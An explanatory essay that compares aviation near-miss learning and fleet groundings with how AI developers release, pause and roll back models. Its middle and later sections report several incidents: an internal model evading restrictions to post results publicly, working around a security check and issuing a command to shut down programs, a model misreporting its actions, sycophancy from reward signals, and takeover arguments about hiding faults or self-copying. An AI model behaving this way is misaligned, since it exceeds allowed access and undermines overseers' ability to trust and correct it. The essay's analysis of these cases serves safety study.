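Regulators acted faster on the A320 in 2025 than on the 737 MAX in 2018, although they knew no more about the cause and had no more authority. Soon after the Lion Air crash, the FAA knew that a false sensor reading had set off MCAS, and it could have grounded the 737 MAX that year. Airbus could point to a likely trigger for the A320 fault, but FlightGlobal's *A320 grounding linked to software update* describes a suspected solar particle strike and an investigation without firm conclusions. The NTSB was still investigating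 when Daniels wrote about it in May 2026.

A larger difference was that the A320 could be fixed much faster. An earlier version of its computer was already available and had a record in service. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) estimates the labor at three hours, or $255, per aircraft, excluding parts. Boeing had no earlier version of the 737 MAX without MCAS, so a grounded fleet had to stay grounded until Boeing had redesigned the software and the FAA had approved it. A regulator can act on a suspicion if a mistake would disrupt flights for only a weekend, but is likely to want stronger evidence before stopping a fleet for months. Everyone probably also acted faster in 2025 because they remembered the 737 MAX, though nobody can measure how much faster.

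AI providers that keep an earlier model available for a rollback are closer to Airbus's position than to Boeing's, as long as the earlier model doesn't have the same fault. But a rollback can also remove improvements. FlightGlobal reports that the A320 update was designed to protect against loss of control, so airlines that removed it lost that protection.

The 737 MAX shows why waiting for a second event can be a mistake when a fault is in the design. After Lion Air, the FAA knew that one bad sensor could lead to a crash and that the rest of the fleet had the same software. The shared design made a second failure of the same kind very likely even before the Ethiopian crash confirmed that it could happen. The FAA's test for the A320 directive was whether the unsafe condition was "likely to exist or develop on other products of the same type design", and a problem on one flight, in which no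 one died, was enough to meet it.

A regulator can't ground a fleet after every strange event, because many of these events have a local cause, such as a damaged part or a mechanic's mistake. But it can ask early whether the cause is local or shared across the fleet. In the JetBlue case, Airbus and the regulators took less than a month to reach an answer they were willing to act on.

### How a shared design helps investigators

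Aircraft of the same type are not always identical. The FAA estimated that about 550 (27%) of the 2,007 A320-family aircraft registered in the US might need the repair, compared with about half worldwide. In the fall of 2026, CBS News' *FAA investigates software glitch in some Boeing 737 Max jets* reported another fault, which could disconnect an automated flight guidance system during an aborted landing. *Why U.S. airlines balked at adopting Boeing's latest 737 Max software versions* (Ostrower, 2026) described it as one of many bugs that had led US airlines to avoid updating their flight management software. Avoiding the updates kept new faults out of part of the fleet, but airlines that delay updates can also miss repairs to old faults.

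When aircraft share a design, investigators can learn about thousands of them by studying one. After the JetBlue incident, they examined the plane's computers at the manufacturer, Thales, in France. Engineers can't reproduce a chance particle strike in flight, but they can corrupt the same data on a test bench and see how the computer responds. Another computer with the same software, hardware and inputs should respond in the same way. Pilots in a simulator can also face the same MCAS failure as the Lion Air crew.

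This consistency can also make grounding a fleet unnecessary. The FAA has ordered US airlines not to take off in dense freezing fog in Airbus A220s from December 14, 2026, because the engines might stall (Miller, 2026, *FAA bars Delta, JetBlue and Breeze Airbus A220 jets from taking off*). The order covers more than 220 aircraft. Airlines can keep flying them in other weather until the engine maker, Pratt & Whitney, finishes validating a fix.

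## Experiments and company studies on learning from near misses

Airbus recalled thousands of aircraft after one briefly lost altitude, killing nobody, while NASA kept flying after foam had repeatedly damaged its orbiters. Researchers have used experiments and the records of airlines and rocket launches to try to explain why people treat some near misses as warnings and others as successes.

### Two readings of the same event

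March, Sproull and Tamuz (1991), in *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer*, describe two ways organizations can learn from very little experience. One is to examine each event in more detail and from more points of view. The other is to simulate experience by working out what else could have happened. For example, if an airliner stops just short of the end of a runway, an investigator can treat that landing as one of many possible landings, some of which would have ended in a crash.

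People can draw opposite lessons from a near miss. A pilot who narrowly avoids another plane has shown both that collisions are a real danger and that pilots can avoid them. Organizations need their members to agree on an interpretation, but the shared interpretation may be wrong. At NASA, for example, many people agreed that foam was a maintenance problem.

A calculation shows when each reading is reasonable. The risk of an accident is the chance that a dangerous situation arises, multiplied by the chance that it ends in harm. A near miss can be a reason to raise the first number and lower the second. Suppose an airline expects one of its planes to enter an occupied runway once in a million flights. It has no idea how often this causes a collision, so it assumes half the time and estimates the risk at one collision in 2 million flights.

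Over the next million flights, it happens ten times without a collision, so the airline now thinks these events are ten times as common as it previously thought. The expected chance of harm after n harmless events is 1/(n + 2), or 1/12 here, by the formula that Littlewood and Strigini applied to a run of successes. The estimated risk rises to one collision in 1.2 million flights, so the near misses are a warning overall. If there had been only one, as the airline expected, the estimate would have fallen to one in 3 million. Near misses are therefore most worrying when they are more common than people thought.

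### The lucky manager and the Mars rover

In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) tested how people interpret near misses. In their first study, students and NASA employees and contractors rated the manager of an unmanned space mission. Under time pressure, the manager had skipped a peer review and had not investigated a possible design flaw. Some participants read that the mission went well. Others read that the flaw caused a problem, but the spacecraft could still send its data because it happened to be at a favorable angle to the Sun. The rest read that the angle was unfavorable and the mission failed.

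The manager made the same decisions each time, and only luck separated the near miss from the failure. Participants rated the manager about as highly after the near miss as after the success, but their ratings after the failure differed significantly. They knew about the bad decisions and the lucky angle, so they had less need to judge the manager partly by results, as outsiders often sensibly do when they can't see everything a manager did.

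Dillon and Tinsley then tested whether near misses change what people do. They asked participants to decide whether a simulated Mars rover should keep driving when a storm was coming. According to a 2011 *Harvard Business Review* article by the two researchers and Peter Madsen, there was a 95% chance of a severe storm, and such a storm had a 40% chance of wrecking the rover's wheels. Driving therefore carried a 38% risk of losing the wheels. Half the participants were also told that the rover had come through earlier storms undamaged. Three-quarters of them chose to drive, compared with 13% of the others.

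This reasoning could have been sound. Suppose the rover had survived three storms. If engineers had based the 40% figure on only five earlier drives, two of which ended in wheel failure, the record would now be two failures in eight drives, or 25%. If they had based it on 1,000 drives, three more safe ones would barely change it. Participants who thought the 40% figure was unreliable therefore had some reason to count the earlier storms.

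Dillon and Tinsley concluded that this explanation did not fully account for the results. People who knew about the near misses felt safer, but they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. Dillon and Tinsley suggest that the feeling comes from quick associations, while the estimate comes from applying rules. If they are right, giving people accurate numbers may not be enough to keep them cautious. An AI company could keep the same estimate in its risk reports for years while its staff became steadily more comfortable with the risk.

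*Construal level theory and risky decision making following near‐miss events* (Kirshner, 2021) examines a related explanation, base-rate neglect, or giving too little weight to how often something happens in general. The theory behind its four studies predicts that people neglect base rates more when they think concretely, because they focus on the details of the case at hand. Someone who pictures this rover rolling out of a storm may give less weight to the 40% figure. Under both explanations, a person can know the right probability and still act as if it were lower.

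The effect is probably weaker in real organizations than in the rover experiment. Participants may have assumed that the researchers mentioned the earlier storms because they mattered. The students received payoffs, so their choices had some consequences, but losing a simulated rover matters less than losing a real one. On the other hand, real managers are often under schedule pressure, which could make them more willing to drive on.

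### Making a near miss look like a warning

The effect of a near miss depends partly on how people think about it. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) examines decisions about evacuating before a hurricane, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season, and drilling for oil in deep water. People underestimated the danger and took more risks when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not happen, but were more willing to protect themselves when they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. For example, a family whose house survived a hurricane may stay for the next one, but might leave if a tree had crushed the empty car outside.

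*What Your Company Can Learn from NASA's Tragedies* (atesmeh, 2014) reports on a study of NASA's safety climate that Madsen co-wrote. The study found that people recognized near misses more often when leaders stressed safety and when leaders emphasized the project's significance.

It is less clear whether managers should punish people for near misses. Dillon and Tinsley say organizations miss a chance to learn when they don't hold managers accountable for near misses. But accountability can make learning harder. In flight simulator experiments, novice pilots learned from a close call when they thought about how they could have acted differently. Those who had to answer to supervisors were less likely to think this way. An analysis of real pilots' reports to NASA showed the same pattern. Confidential reporting may therefore help the pilot who writes a report as well as the pilots who later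 read it.

These findings are easier to reconcile if an organization judges decisions separately from their outcomes. It can ask a manager why the team skipped a review, whether or not the mission succeeded, without punishing the engineer who reported the flaw.

### Which near misses airlines learned from

*Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) tested whether the same weakness affects real companies, using data on 64 US airlines from 1990 to 2007. Airlines were a hard test for the theory because, in Madsen's view, they pay more attention to near misses than any other industry does.

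The team used a statistical model called a fixed-effects Poisson regression, which suits counts of rare events. In a simplified form, it is

ln(expected accidents) = a + b × (earlier near misses) + other factors

where a is different for each airline and captures lasting differences between airlines, such as the routes they fly. The model therefore compares each airline mainly with itself at other times. A negative b means that an airline tends to have fewer accidents after it has had more near misses. If b were −0.05, for example, ten extra near misses would go with about 39% fewer accidents.

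Airlines improved after their own accidents and those of other airlines, but they improved after near misses only when the danger was obvious. Claims Journal's *Airlines Aren't Learning Enough From Near Misses* (2016) reports that airlines learned from near misses such as fires and ice on the wings, because these had caused accidents before. They paid less attention to events that had not yet caused an accident, such as a plane rolling on the runway when it should have been stationary.

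According to Claims Journal's *Airlines Learn From Accident Close Calls, Room for Improvement Still Needed* (2015), the industry learns from a near miss only if it recognizes the event as a type of near miss and knows that this type has caused accidents. An approach that is too fast or too steep usually still ends in a safe landing, so a crew can easily treat it as a success. In March 2000, Southwest Airlines Flight 1455 landed much too fast at Burbank, California, ran off the end of the runway and stopped in a street near a gas station. Dozens of people were injured, but nobody died.

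The close encounters near Reagan National Airport met only the second condition. Everyone knew that midair collisions are deadly, but the industry had not agreed on what counted as a close encounter.

Madsen and colleagues found that airlines were bad at learning from near misses when the hazard had not already caused accidents, despite decades of reporting and a strong interest in safety. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes AI will follow aviation's path, because near misses are most useful if people can learn from them before the first disaster. AI developers should expect more trouble than airlines, because their systems can fail in ways that have never caused a known accident. An airline that finds ice on a wing can look up earlier crashes, but a developer whose agent has copied a password to the wrong place, with no visible harm, may have no comparable disaster to point to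 when asking for money to fix the problem.

However, the lack of improvement does not prove that airlines ignored these events. If a type of near miss hardly ever leads to an accident, preventing it would barely change the number of accidents, and the difference could easily be too small to detect in a study of 64 airlines. Some of the events may also have been harmless. Researchers could find out by checking whether airlines changed their procedures after each type of near miss, and whether the same near misses then became less common.

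The finding that airlines learn from their own accidents also needs some caution. Accidents are so rare that an airline may have only one in 18 years. That airline has no accident the following year whether or not it learned anything, so comparing it with itself over time can make it seem to have improved. The comparison between obvious and less obvious near misses is not affected in the same way, because the model uses near misses to predict accidents, which are a different kind of event.

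*Airlines aren't learning enough from near misses, research says* (2016) reports that the researchers recommend expanding the range of near misses that people report and looking for the root causes of anything that departs from normal. Madsen suggests starting with events that the industry once considered unacceptable but now accepts because it sees them so often. This is very close to Vaughan's normalization of deviance, and it suggests that airlines can have the same problem as the Shuttle program.

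### Learning from failed and successful launches

Rocket launches fail fairly often and the failures are hard to hide, so researchers can compare learning from failures with learning from successes. In "Failing to Learn?" (2010), Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai found that organizations around the world that launch rockets into orbit learned more from failures than from successes, and more from large failures than from small ones. The organizations also retained what they learned from failures longer than what they learned from successes.

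Most learning can still come from successes, because they are far more common than failures. Suppose one failure teaches an organization as much as ten successes, and one launch in 25 fails. The 24 successes would still account for about 70% of what it learned. That would fit the Shuttle's history, where the estimated risk fell by much more than the redesigns after the two disasters can explain.

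A launch record also counts near misses as successes. A Shuttle flight that returned with eroded O-rings is recorded the same way as one with no damage. Organizations may learn little from success partly because they don't look for what nearly went wrong.

Performance can also improve after a failure for other reasons. Failures cluster in a new rocket's first few flights, so rapid improvement after an early one might have happened anyway. A large failure also brings investigators and money, and may force an organization to stop launching while it makes repairs. A study of launch records can't easily separate these effects from a change in how people understood the danger.

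### Combining the two kinds of evidence

The experiments and the company studies have nearly opposite weaknesses. Dillon and Tinsley decided at random who learned about the earlier storms, so they can be fairly confident that this information changed people's choices. But each participant decided alone, without colleagues who might object or a regulator to answer to. The company studies include these influences, but the researchers could not choose which airlines had near misses, and an airline that records many might be dangerous or might have unusually honest pilots.

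For the book *Close Calls*, Carl Macrae did fieldwork with flight safety investigators at five large airlines and two air safety agencies in the UK and Australia, according to LSE Blogs. He found that they judged an incident largely by how much protection was left when it ended. By this measure, two planes passing safely by chance, with no protection left, is more serious than two passing safely because a controller noticed the conflict early, when several protections remained. Investigators can therefore treat a harmless event as serious before a similar one kills someone.

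AI companies could test their staff much as Dillon and Tinsley tested their participants. A company could take a record of an agent that deleted files without permission and write two endings, one in which a backup existed by chance and one in which the files were lost. It would then give each reviewer one version at random. If reviewers rated the version with the backup as much less serious, the company could have them judge future incidents before telling them the outcome.

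## How AI developers release, pause and withdraw models

AI developers have much shorter safety records than airlines, but some have published accounts of releases that went wrong. The most detailed come from OpenAI, which argues that releasing models helps make them safe. Outsiders can check only parts of these accounts, but the accounts give some idea of whether the company learns from mistakes as airlines do.

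### The case for learning from use

OpenAI's argument for iterative deployment depends on AI improving gradually. If each model is only somewhat more capable than the last, OpenAI argues, the public has time to adapt, and the company can see how people misuse its models and direct its safety research accordingly. It doesn't think theory and laboratory tests can replace this experience, because nobody can predict every problem. If a future model were too dangerous to release, OpenAI might release only the tools or technologies the model had developed.

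Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, praised most of OpenAI's document in March 2025 but objected to its account of GPT-2. OpenAI had attributed its caution in 2019 to an old belief that AGI would arrive suddenly. *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Brundage, who had worked on the release, disagreed. OpenAI first gave some journalists access to a demonstration, then released a partial version, and released the full model months later, sharing what it had learned at each step. In Brundage's view, this was already iterative deployment, and none of it assumed a sudden jump to AGI.

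Brundage was more worried about the burden of proof. The document seemed to imply that anyone who wants to delay a release needs "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers", and that otherwise the company should keep releasing models. NASA's managers had also put the burden of proof on those who wanted to delay before Challenger's last launch.

GPT-2 turned out to be fairly harmless, but OpenAI had to decide how to release it before knowing that. People could download the model, so OpenAI could not have withdrawn it after release. That was a good reason to release a smaller version first, whatever anyone believed about AGI.

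The evidence a company needs before delaying a release should depend largely on whether it can undo the harm. Suppose another month of testing would cost $10 million and would find any serious fault. The testing is worth paying for if the chance of a fault, multiplied by the harm it would do, is more than $10 million. If a quick rollback would limit the harm to $50 million, the chance of a fault would have to be above 20%. If the harm would be permanent and cost $1 billion, a chance of just over 1% would be enough.

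Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, also told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a company releases models very often and changes little each time. He was not convinced that OpenAI's successive systems would differ so little. A new model generation is a larger step than an update, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes Astra as the first model the company judged able to find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

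### The flattering update of April 2025

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the model most ChatGPT users talked to at the time, and it finished the next day. The updated model was sycophantic, or too eager to please. It flattered users, but it also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI noted in its first statement on the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

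The fault came from training. OpenAI scores a model's answers on qualities such as correctness and safety, then adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. This update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to like answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the new score weakened the main one, which had been limiting flattery. Other changes, including better use of the model's memory of each user, had looked beneficial individually but may have made the problem worse in combination.

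OpenAI had checked the update in several ways before launch:

| Check | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Automated tests of ability and behavior | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like it |
| Hands-on sessions with expert testers | Some felt the model was slightly off |
| Test for sycophancy | Not part of the release process |

The company went ahead because users had responded well, and it later called this the wrong decision. A larger trial would probably not have helped, because the trial judged the model partly by thumbs-up ratings, which tend to favor flattering models and had helped to cause the fault in the first place. Training and testing therefore shared a weakness, much as a computer and its backup can share a software error.

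The expert testers provided a more independent check, but they had only an impression, and the numbers were favorable. The engineers who worried about cold weather before Challenger's last launch also lacked data. OpenAI's decision was easier to defend than NASA's because OpenAI could restore the old model within days.

OpenAI monitored use of the new version over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night the company reduced much of the harm by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems. Free users got the old version back first, and paying users were due to follow later on April 29, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI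 rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

The episode lasted about five days, whereas Airbus and the regulators took nearly a month to act on the A320's software. But flattery is an unusually easy fault to spot because users can see it in their own conversations.

OpenAI published its longer account on May 2. Willison (2025), who had criticized the first statement as thin, compared this one to a good report on a service outage. OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let problems such as deception or an unreliable personality block a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' judgment and user trials looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try some models early and to announce even small updates, since it had not announced this one.

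Airlines improved in much the same way, by explaining a failure publicly and changing the procedure that had allowed it. But OpenAI investigated itself, and no outside body had the powers over ChatGPT that the NTSB and the FAA have over airlines.

### A model paused inside the company

The second case never reached ordinary users. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. The model could work alone for very long periods, and the company let some staff use it under monitoring. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published that July, describes what happened next.

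Earlier models usually stopped and went back to the user when they ran into a restriction, but this one often kept trying to get around it. In one test, OpenAI told the model to post its results only in the company's internal chat. The task's instructions, which came from a public competition, asked for results on a public website. The model followed the competition's instructions and got past the restrictions meant to prevent outside access. In another case, it worked around a security check while trying to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem.

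OpenAI's tests had missed this behavior. Many safety controls check one action at a time, but over hours or days a model can take a series of steps that each look acceptable and together produce something nobody would have approved. The company paused internal use of the model. It wrote new tests based on the failures and trained the model to remember instructions better, because it had found its models got worse at this during long tasks. It also built a monitor that checks the whole sequence of actions and can pause the work until the user has looked at it.

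OpenAI tested these safeguards by recreating a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged those they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access, and by July 20 it had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards in several weeks of use.

This is good evidence that OpenAI dealt with the failures it had seen, but weak evidence about other kinds of failure, because the recreated situations all came from known incidents. The record since then is also hard to interpret because OpenAI did not report how many tasks the model had done, so outsiders cannot use the rule of three to calculate how high the remaining risk might be.

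OpenAI rated one of the actions that the safeguards missed as "low severity". The model gave a command to shut down every program it had permission to stop on the machine it was using, but the command timed out before it took effect. Perhaps nothing important was running there and the rating was fair. But if the rating depended on the command failing, OpenAI made the same mistake as the people in Dillon and Tinsley's study who rated the lucky manager highly.

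### Stopping before release

OpenAI also began to pause or cancel work before release. In August 2026, after an incident that affected the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped some training of its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until August 28, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It also expanded its monitoring, which it estimated would need about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

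When Astra was nearly ready, OpenAI planned to release the model's hacking abilities in stages. A small group of testers, including the US government and organizations that protect critical infrastructure, would get full access first. Fortune (2026) reported that the company would give more people access once it was confident that the model helped defenders without creating too much potential for misuse.

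In late September OpenAI canceled the planned October release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) cites Wall Street Journal reporting that the model was less lazy than its predecessor, but was not always honest about what it had done and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (IANS, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" in these areas.

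After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to let this kind of problem block a launch, and it kept that promise sixteen months later. That is a better record than NASA's before the Columbia accident, when it kept launching the Shuttle even though foam had repeatedly broken off the external tank and struck the orbiter.

But OpenAI gave up fairly little by canceling GPT-6.1 Astra, because it had released GPT-6 Astra that same month and its customers already had a strong model. A better test of the company's caution would be a doubtful result while a competitor was ahead. At NASA, too, schedule pressure did the most harm when the danger was ambiguous.

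Competition has already undermined Anthropic's commitment to pause the training of powerful models if their abilities outgrew its means of controlling them. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). A developer that pauses alone may fall behind less careful ones.

### What a rollback can and can't undo

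Rollback is easier for an AI provider than for an airline because one central change reaches every user, whereas mechanics had to visit each A320.

That works only for copies the provider controls. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produced, so that anyone can run the model. If the model is faulty, the developer can publish a better one and ask people to switch, but it can't delete the copies people already have. OpenAI says a developer should consider how malicious users might alter a model before sharing its weights. For example, they could retrain the model to answer requests it used to refuse.

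A rollback also can't reverse what an agent has already done. OpenAI quickly closed the public post that its long-running model had made, but other competitors had already seen it. According to OpenAI, six later record-breaking entries cited the method in that post. One came from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the same task. This leak did little harm because the method was a faster way to train a small language model. If the post had contained patients' medical records, closing it would not have made them private again.

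People can also become attached to a model that its provider wants to withdraw. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users objected that the company brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers within days. Businesses have more practical reasons to resist. A hospital that has spent months testing a record-keeping tool with one model would need to test it again with another, and until then it might prefer a model with a known fault to one it hasn't tested. The more people depend on a model, the stronger the evidence a provider is likely to want before withdrawing it, and the FAA had a similar reason to hesitate over grounding the 737 MAX.

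Somebody also has to notice a fault before the developer can respond to it. Users complained about flattery within days, but a less visible fault, like GPT-5.1's calculator hacking, could go unnoticed for much longer.

### The comparison with a space probe

In all these cases OpenAI still controlled the computers that ran its models. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has warned for two decades that AI could destroy humanity, is concerned with failures that would take this control away. *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (Yudkowsky, 2026) argues that artificial superintelligence (ASI, or AI far more capable than any human) resembles a space probe, because engineers can't reach a probe to repair it after launch.

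One example is Viking 1, which NASA landed on Mars in 1976. Its engineers knew they might need to fix problems later, so they designed the lander to receive new software by radio. In November 1982 they sent an update to protect its aging battery, but the update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The lander could no longer receive instructions, including any that would have corrected the mistake, and NASA never regained contact.

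Viking 1 had already worked for six years when it was lost, though NASA had planned for about 90 days, so its loss is weak evidence against the usefulness of remote repairs. Yudkowsky also thinks they have some use. He compares them to an airplane's wings, which hold the plane up but don't remove its weight, so the plane falls if they stop working. Similarly, a rollback keeps an AI system correctable only while the provider can detect the fault and still controls the machines. A model could defeat a rollback by hiding its faults or copying itself to other computers.

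His other main example is Mars Observer, which NASA launched in 1992 at a cost of $813 million. NASA lost contact with the probe three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. Investigators' best guess was that fuel and oxidizer had slowly leaked past a valve during the eleven-month flight, collected in the pipes and exploded when the engine was needed. NASA had experience with earlier probes, could test parts in vacuum chambers and knew the relevant physics extremely well. But no test on Earth reproduced eleven months of slow leakage without gravity.

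Yudkowsky applies this to AI in the following steps:

1. At some point an AI system will be capable of killing everyone if something goes badly enough wrong.
2. Nobody can learn from that failure afterwards, so developers have to work out how to prevent it by studying systems that can't kill everyone.
3. Those systems are weaker and are used in different conditions. They may also behave well because they can tell that a takeover would fail.
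4. Developers understand AI much less well than NASA understood its probes, and the change in conditions will be larger. A method that worked on weaker systems is therefore likely to fail on the one that matters.

The third step is the main difference from spaceflight. Mars Observer's valve leaked because of its materials and the conditions around it, whether or not anyone was testing it. Yudkowsky compares testing an AI to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether they can be trusted with a billion, when even a dishonest person has good reason to return the ten dollars to get the billion.

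Yudkowsky also rejects the reply that developers will get many attempts because AI will improve gradually. France fought many engagements against Germany in 1940 and could lose one without losing the country. But its preparations, including the Maginot Line, together amounted to a single attempt at defending itself, and it could not rebuild the line after the defeat. By this reasoning, billions of safe conversations could all belong to one attempt to control superintelligence. His earlier essay *AGI Ruin* (2022) left open the possibility that human science could solve the problem given a century and unlimited retries. He expects humanity to fail largely because it won't have either.

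### How much survivable failures can teach

Yudkowsky and his main critics agree that some failures with very powerful AI would be final, and that developers can learn something from weaker systems. They disagree about how much developers can learn and whether it will be enough.

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied to Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*. He accepted that developers have to get the first "critical" try right, but said Yudkowsky often slid from this to the claim that they can't learn anything beforehand. Christiano expected them to learn a lot, because they can create small versions of the failures they fear, including an AI that pretends to be well behaved. He also saw no reason to expect a sudden leap from weak to strong systems, since developers can keep training and correcting a model as it becomes more intelligent.

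Christiano was less optimistic about whether companies would use what they learned. A badly designed airliner crashes, which forces its manufacturer to fix it. A company can probably build a profitable AI product without solving the deeper problem of control, so nothing forces it to solve that problem until it is too late. He therefore thought the need to succeed on the first critical try made the institutional problem much harder but affected the scientific one less. The flattering GPT-4o fits this concern in one respect, because its flattery helped it do well in the user trial.

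Sam Marks, another alignment researcher, complained in 2022 that Yudkowsky's framing played down trial and error with safer systems, and he restated this view in a comment on Yudkowsky's 2026 essay. Marks wrote that there is some chance at each level of AI ability of a catastrophe from which humanity can't recover, and that work with less capable AI can reduce that chance substantially. This work includes safety research, protecting society against attacks, and using weaker AI systems to help with the research. Its value depends on how much time people have, how well they use it, and how closely the weaker systems resemble the stronger ones. Marks thought the essay had not addressed how large this reduction would be.

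Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who mostly sides with Yudkowsky, pointed out in the same discussion that if there are two critical tries, each with an independent one-in-three chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure is more than half (1 − (2/3)², or about 56%). If earlier work halved the risk of each try to one in six, the total would fall to about 31%. Both numbers are terrible for an event that could kill everyone, but the reduction would be worth a great deal of research. Kokotajlo himself estimated an 80% or 90% chance of losing control if companies continue to race each other.

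*On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* (Carlsmith, 2024) distinguishes between whether a failure would be final and whether it is likely, two ideas that people often combine. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith notes that taking a sip from a new bottle of water is also a critical try, since the water could be poisoned and the drinker would not get to learn from the mistake. Nobody worries about it, because poison is so unlikely.

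People also sometimes succeed at difficult things on the first try. Carlsmith's example is the Moon landing, which NASA practiced for in similar but less dangerous conditions. Apollo 10 flew to within about nine miles of the surface two months before Apollo 11 landed. Carlsmith thinks much of the worry about AI comes from a separate claim, that developers can't find conditions similar enough to learn from. He considers this claim especially important when an AI is trying to defeat its tests, but does not try to settle whether it is true.

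Carlsmith also suggests lowering the stakes of the critical try by keeping other institutions and defenses strong enough that no single AI system could take over, so that a failure by one would be survivable. He thinks this is harder against many AI systems that act together, or that all seek power at around the same time without coordinating. Copies of one model would be especially likely to do the latter because they share the same faults.

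OpenAI's record offers some evidence for both sides on how well lessons carry over from one model to the next. Its earlier models had often stayed within restrictions only because they gave up, so their good behavior was a poor guide to how a more persistent model would behave. But that model's failures were survivable, and the tests OpenAI built from them led to safer behavior once the model was back in use.

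The Astra models give a similarly mixed result. OpenAI used the Hugging Face incident to build a test of whether a model would attack nearby systems when it had trouble with its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous leading model, tried to do so in 56% of the tests with its usual safeguards removed, and Astra never did. Astra may have learned to respect limits, or it may have recognized the test. GPT-6.1 Astra was only an update, but it was worse at asking permission and at reporting its actions honestly. OpenAI's tests caught this before release, so its earlier lessons had improved its checks but had not reliably improved the next model.

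## How one AI model behaves differently for different users

OpenAI tests, releases and withdraws its models one version at a time, but a version doesn't behave the same way for every user. Two people can ask the same version the same question and get answers that differ in length, tone and sometimes substance. Some of these differences are deliberate and useful, while others are faults that only some users run into. A person who sees only their own conversations has trouble telling the faults from the deliberate differences.

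### Where the differences come from

Part of the variation is chance. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next word, then picks one at random according to those probabilities. Suppose it gives the correct dose of a drug a 98% chance and a wrong dose a 2% chance. About one user in 50 will get the wrong dose, and if that user asks again in a new conversation, the model will probably give the right one.

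The instructions also vary. A company that builds a product on a model writes its own system prompt, so a bank's assistant and a children's tutor can run on the same model and behave quite differently. Small changes to these instructions can have side effects. In April 2026 Anthropic told the models in Claude Code, its programming agent, to keep final answers under 100 words unless the task needed more. Weeks of internal testing had found no problem, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. A broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one measure, and the company removed the instruction after four days.

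The model also rereads the conversation before each reply, so something the user mentioned an hour ago can change the next answer. When a conversation grows too long for the model to read at once, Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, has the model write a summary and continue from that. Tibo (2025) reports in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* that the agent performs worse the more often the conversation is summarized in a session.

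Memory features carry information between conversations. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) explains that these systems extract short notes from old conversations, look up the relevant ones when the user returns, and add them to the text the model reads. A model's behavior also depends on the user's language, because models learn from far more text in some languages than in others.

Even identical requests can go to different machines or different models. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Daniel Vaughan, 2026) describes how OpenAI sends Codex requests that look like hacking to GPT-5.2, a less capable model. After repeated flags, OpenAI can reroute every request from an account. Codex displays a notice, but users can miss the change or its cause. In *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026), a user reports noticing only that the agent had become slower and felt different. The other model's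 name was in the program's technical logs. ChatGPT also moved some emotional conversations from GPT-4o to another model, according to DigitPatrox's *OpenAI is routing GPT-4o to safety models when it detects harmful activities*.

Finally, providers give different versions of a product to different users, either to compare the versions or to introduce a change gradually. They often control this with software switches called feature flags. When OpenAI's Codex team investigated complaints in October 2025, it removed more than 60 flags and began removing 80 more. Even 20 on/off flags allow about a million combinations, which is too many to test.

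### Three faults at once

In August 2025, three faults in the systems that run Anthropic's models each affected a different group of users. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes them in unusual detail.

On August 5 the company began mistakenly sending about 0.8% of requests for its Claude Sonnet 4 model to servers meant for much longer conversations, where the answers were worse. A routine change on August 29 to how it spread work among servers sent many more requests to the wrong ones. In the worst hour, on August 31, the fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of the people using Claude Code in this period had at least one message go to the wrong servers. The problem was much rarer for customers who reached Claude through other companies, peaking at 0.18% of requests on Amazon's service and staying below one in 250,000 on Google's.

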